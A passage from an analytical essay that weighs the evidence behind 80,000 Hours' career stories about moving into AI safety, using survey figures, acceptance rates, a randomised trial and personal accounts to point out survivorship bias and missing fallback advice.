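Later contact may have mattered more. 80,000 Hours began ranking AI as its top problem in 2016, Gleave started his doctorate in 2017, and Whittlestone moved into AI policy in 2018. The organisation and the people around it could have drawn them into AI, but other explanations fit the timing equally well. AI was advancing quickly, and Whittlestone mentions DeepMind's progress as one reason for her interest. Gleave had come top of his year in computer science at Cambridge, so AI research was an obvious option for him with or without career advice.

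Gleave and Bankman-Fried both turned towards trading after contact with 80,000 Hours. Gleave later founded FAR.AI and Bankman-Fried founded FTX, neither of which anyone had predicted. Anyone who traces FAR.AI back to the 2013 advice should also trace FTX back to it. I would put little weight on either connection, because years of other decisions came in between.

In 2014, 80,000 Hours said it would consider a better test, a randomised trial of its coaching. Staff would choose at random which suitable applicants to offer calls, then compare how many from each group were working on AI several years later. The 2013 collections have no comparison group, because everyone in them had already come into contact with 80,000 Hours.

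## How the stories compare with surveys and with other people's attempts

80,000 Hours also publishes figures on far larger groups than the people it profiles. Most prominently, it gives two figures on its advising page for the thousands of people it has advised: 95% would recommend advising to a friend, and 76% reported switching to career plans that they expected to do more good.

### What the 95% and 76% measure

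80,000 Hours gives no sample size, response rate or date for either figure. Both appeared on the November 2025 version of its page *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* and had not changed by September 2026. They probably come from one past survey, because a running count would have changed slightly over ten months of calls.

The response rate matters because people who changed their plans have more reason to answer than people who found the call a waste of time. If, hypothetically, a third of advisees answered, 80,000 Hours would know of a change in plans for only about 25% of the people it advised.

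The 76% also counts plans, and each person judged the impact of their own plans. Someone who decided to work on AI safety but never found a job in the field could honestly say yes. Some people change their plans without a call. In its open survey of early 2014, 80,000 Hours found that about a third of the significant changes came only from reading online content.

The 95% figure measures satisfaction, and it is easy to satisfy people with a free conversation. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, reports that fellows rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 out of 10, but warns that such scores "could be easily gamed" and aren't the same as research impact. 80,000 Hours doesn't give this warning about its own figure.

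### Who gets a call

Most applicants for advising never speak to an adviser. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives the number of applications and calls for each year, and the average score out of 7 for how useful people found the calls.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Usefulness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
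| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Calls per 100 applications is only a rough guide to the acceptance rate, because some people have more than one call and some accepted applicants presumably never book. But applications grew tenfold in four years while calls grew less than fivefold. 80,000 Hours has also raised its bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. It has also started offering calls to promising people who haven't applied.

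The automated screening system may now reject or accept an applicant without a person looking at the application, if 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the system's decisions match staff judgement. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours nevertheless told unsuccessful applicants, "We read every application individually", a sentence it had removed by September 2026. Applicants who think the system made the wrong decision can ask for a second review.

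This screening limits what we can conclude from the 76%. 80,000 Hours prefers motivated people who already know some of its ideas, and many of them were probably about to change their plans anyway. An average applicant also can't use the figure to judge what to expect, because in 2024 there was only one call for every seven applications.

The usefulness scores are better evidence for the service. They barely changed while screening became much tighter, so selecting people who are easier to please probably doesn't explain them. 80,000 Hours tells unsuccessful applicants that its decision sometimes depends on whether an adviser knows of a suitable role or contact at the time, so a rejection isn't a reliable judgement of their prospects. They can reapply or use its experimental AI advisor, which needs no application.

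Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a randomised trial like the one 80,000 Hours considered in 2014, using hour-long calls similar in style to 80,000 Hours' own. The charity randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to invite to a call and turned down the rest. Six months later it asked both groups about their careers. The invited group did better on some measures, but the difference in career plans wasn't statistically significant. More people in the control group failed to complete the follow-up survey, which could have distorted the comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data and found no significant differences.

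A trial of 134 people could easily miss a useful effect, so this isn't evidence that calls do nothing. But the benefit looks much less certain once there is a control group. 80,000 Hours still treats the question as unsettled. In 2026, its *Open position* advertised for advisers who might also design and run the analyses "that tell us whether advising is working".

### From a better plan to an impressive story

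The 2022 user survey covered more than advising, and staff tried to reach people who hadn't benefited much from the service. According to *2022 80,000 Hours user survey results*, they emailed some rejected applicants as well as everyone they had advised. They also wrote to people already recorded as successes, and team leads sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. The respondents were therefore mixed, but enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. About 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours.

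Staff reported 2,138 responses. About half of the respondents, 1,021, said 80,000 Hours had increased the social impact of their career. Only 266 had taken a different job or course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. That is a generous test, because someone 70% likely to make the change anyway would pass it. After reading the answers, staff picked out 69 cases where the organisation's influence seemed moderately impressive and 19 where it seemed most impressive.

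Those 19 are fewer than 1% of the respondents, and they are the kind of people an organisation would want to profile. 80,000 Hours held more than 2,800 advising calls in 2023 and 2024, and its review lists at least five career stories added between 2023 and mid-2025, including those of Ethan Perez, Rashida Polk and Katie Hearsum. Hearsum chairs the board of the 80,000 Hours Foundation, the charity that owns the organisation's intellectual property.

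Another 26 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, mostly because it had demoralised them or led them to a job that suited them badly. The number is small, but demoralised people are likely to have unsubscribed from the newsletter and missed the survey.

The number of people who found work through the job board is a more concrete measure. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who got a job or other opportunity through the board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. Visitors clicked on vacancies more than 960,000 times that year. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports about 181 more placements, identified through a later survey of 91 organisations. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, job board applicants made up about a fifth of the top candidates. Employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024.

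Headhunting helps fewer people. 80,000 Hours staff search a database of more than 16,000 candidates on behalf of employers. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that this has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

### What employers want and whom fellowships accept

Employers' descriptions of what they need sound encouraging. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on responses from 38 people running leading organisations in the field. Several said that talent or one to three years of relevant experience, together with a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. For AI policy, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. Respondents found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI.

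Two other sets of interviews suggest that employers are more demanding than the career stories imply. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people who had a strong track record and could lead work independently from the start. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors. As a result, the organisations became extremely selective, and promising candidates couldn't get in.

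These findings are compatible, because two years of experience may be enough to do a job but not to get it when other applicants have ten. 80,000 Hours asked employers what a suitable candidate looks like, and their answers don't show how many suitable candidates they turn away.

The fellowships that employers recommend are hard to get into. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR, which matches people with mentors for research projects, accepts a larger share. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR sensibly advises people to apply to many projects, but these figures may overstate the benefit, because keener or better-prepared people probably send more applications.

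In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular research streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS made no offer. SPAR also sent a rejection, but two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and wrote to ask what had happened. There had been a misunderstanding about the selection process, and yeedrag got a place. An applicant whose mentors hadn't written would probably have taken the rejection as final.

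People who get into fellowships tend to stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. Pivotal names employers of some of its 129 alumni, including the UK's AI Security Institute and DeepMind, but doesn't report what share of them work in the field. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, but warns that the 123 who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful.

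MATS has an impressive 80% success rate, but it chooses its fellows for their promise as researchers, and some would have found work in the field without the program. A fair test would be to check how many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place now work on AI safety.

### Why the missing failures matter

The same problem affects any lesson readers draw from a trait the profiled people share. For example, several had an introduction from an adviser, but this doesn't show that introductions greatly improve the odds.

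Suppose 1,000 people try to enter AI safety and 100 succeed, 80 of whom had an introduction. A careers charity profiles five of the successful people, all of whom had introductions. Whether people with introductions had better odds depends on how many of the 900 unsuccessful people also had one.

| Unsuccessful people with an introduction | Success rate with one | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
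| 80 of 900 | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 840 (about 2%) |
| 720 of 900 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 880 of 900 | 80 of 960 (about 8%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The five profiles would be identical in all three cases. Introductions would be associated with much better odds of success in the first case, no difference in the second, and much worse odds in the third. Profiling 50 people instead of five wouldn't help, because the missing number is about people who failed.

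80,000 Hours' stories are especially poor evidence on whether introductions help. The organization chooses people it helped, and making introductions is one of its main ways of helping, so introductions would appear often in the stories even if they were useless. Counting the failures too would make the evidence much better, but it wouldn't entirely settle the matter, since advisers may introduce the people they already expect to do well. SPAR's acceptance rates are more informative than a page of alumni profiles because they include the people it rejected.

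### Accounts from people without a profile

Some people have described their own attempts in more detail than the 80,000 Hours stories do. Cameron Holmes had spent over a decade building software products in finance and had two young daughters. "I applied to ten things and didn't even get an interview," he recalls. He studied in the evenings around a full-time job, took a BlueDot course and had advising from 80,000 Hours. He ruled out short-term and grant-funded work because his family needed stability. After 18 months of exploration, he became a research manager at MATS in January 2025, taking a substantial pay cut.

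The job-seeker with 50 rejections was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience. By his count, he spent about 740 hours on the career change between late 2023 and the end of 2024, including about 136 one-to-one conversations. He applied for 24 jobs in 2024 and 27 more in the first four months of 2025, so the 50 rejections must cover both years and all but one of his applications. In June 2025 he became operations director at MATS.

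He thinks he got the job with skills he had before he started. Along the way he gained knowledge of the field and people who could vouch for him, partly through six months as an unpaid, part-time chief operating officer for a small research group. He found most vacancies through the 80,000 Hours job board and also had a consultation with the organisation. He acknowledges that he could afford a long search because he had savings and a supportive family.

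80,000 Hours could truthfully have said only that each man became worried about AI, got some advice and now works at MATS. That version would have left out the rejections, the unpaid work and the pay cut, which a reader with a mortgage most needs to know about.

Both men succeeded, however, and people who succeed are probably more willing to write about it. The consultant's account is stronger evidence than most because he published his first version in March 2025, while he was still looking and didn't know whether he would succeed.

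A set of interviews with experienced professionals includes people who are still trying to move into AI safety. Thirteen of them, who averaged 15 years of experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven wanted better feedback, since many candidates never learn why an employer turned them down. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be over-represented.

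One organisation in the same study received 670 applications for a single post. Many such applications are weak, and recruiters complained of CVs written by AI and of applicants who couldn't discuss their own experience. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. If there is only one job, at least 19 of them will be rejected, however well they have followed the advice.

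### Narrow advice and missing fallback plans

Some readers have long complained that 80,000 Hours doesn't prepare people for this outcome. In a widely discussed critique written after the organisation's 2017 annual report, one reader argued that most people who aim for its top recommendations will end up on their backup plan, but that its website had almost no concrete advice on how to make one. The critic also found the site vague about what candidates need to get particular jobs. Many of the critic's friends said reading it left them "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless".

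80,000 Hours replied that it could serve a broad audience of graduates or concentrate on filling the most important skill gaps, but didn't have the staff to do both well. It thought filling the skill gaps would do more good. It apologised for contradictory advice on building career capital (skills, contacts and reputation that help someone later), but disputed that a large share of readers felt demoralised, because others had told it the opposite.

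On fallback plans, 80,000 Hours pointed to a planning tool with prompts for a Plan B, an easier option to switch to, and a Plan Z for when everything goes wrong, such as moving back in with parents or sleeping on a friend's sofa. The critic replied that many people don't have those options. 80,000 Hours thought that advice for such situations was already available elsewhere.

The reply is a reasonable defence of how a small charity spends its time. 80,000 Hours has also openly listed services it can't provide, so that other groups can fill the gaps, and kinds of people for whom its articles aren't the best introduction. But readers still need a backup plan when deciding whether to apply for a fellowship, especially if it takes only 3% of applicants. The organisation's newer suggestions for people who stay in their present jobs help somewhat, at least for those who haven't already resigned.

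### Who seems to be missing

All but one of the people in the October 2013 collection had been students, so it included almost no one in mid-career. The newer stories are more varied. Polk had worked for years as a nurse, and Rosie Campbell already had an engineering job. In the 2022 survey, 34% of respondents were 35 or older. 80,000 Hours doesn't usually give ages in its stories, so they can't be compared exactly with the survey. But its accounts of Perez, Campbell, Zac Kenton and Cullen O'Keefe don't mention supporting a family during the move, which Holmes had to do.

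The survey summary covers age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not country, so it can't show whether the stories neglect people outside the United States and Britain. Perez and Campbell both built their careers in AI safety in the United States. People elsewhere face obstacles that these two stories don't cover, such as getting a visa for a multi-day work trial. They may also have advantages, because employers struggle to find Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

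The stories almost by definition leave out people who tried and left. Even career changes that have been counted as successes sometimes never happen. HIP, which runs career programmes for experienced professionals, recently removed a small number from its totals for this reason. 80,000 Hours could learn a good deal by profiling a few people whose plans failed. It could look first among the 26 people who told it in 2022 that it had reduced their impact.
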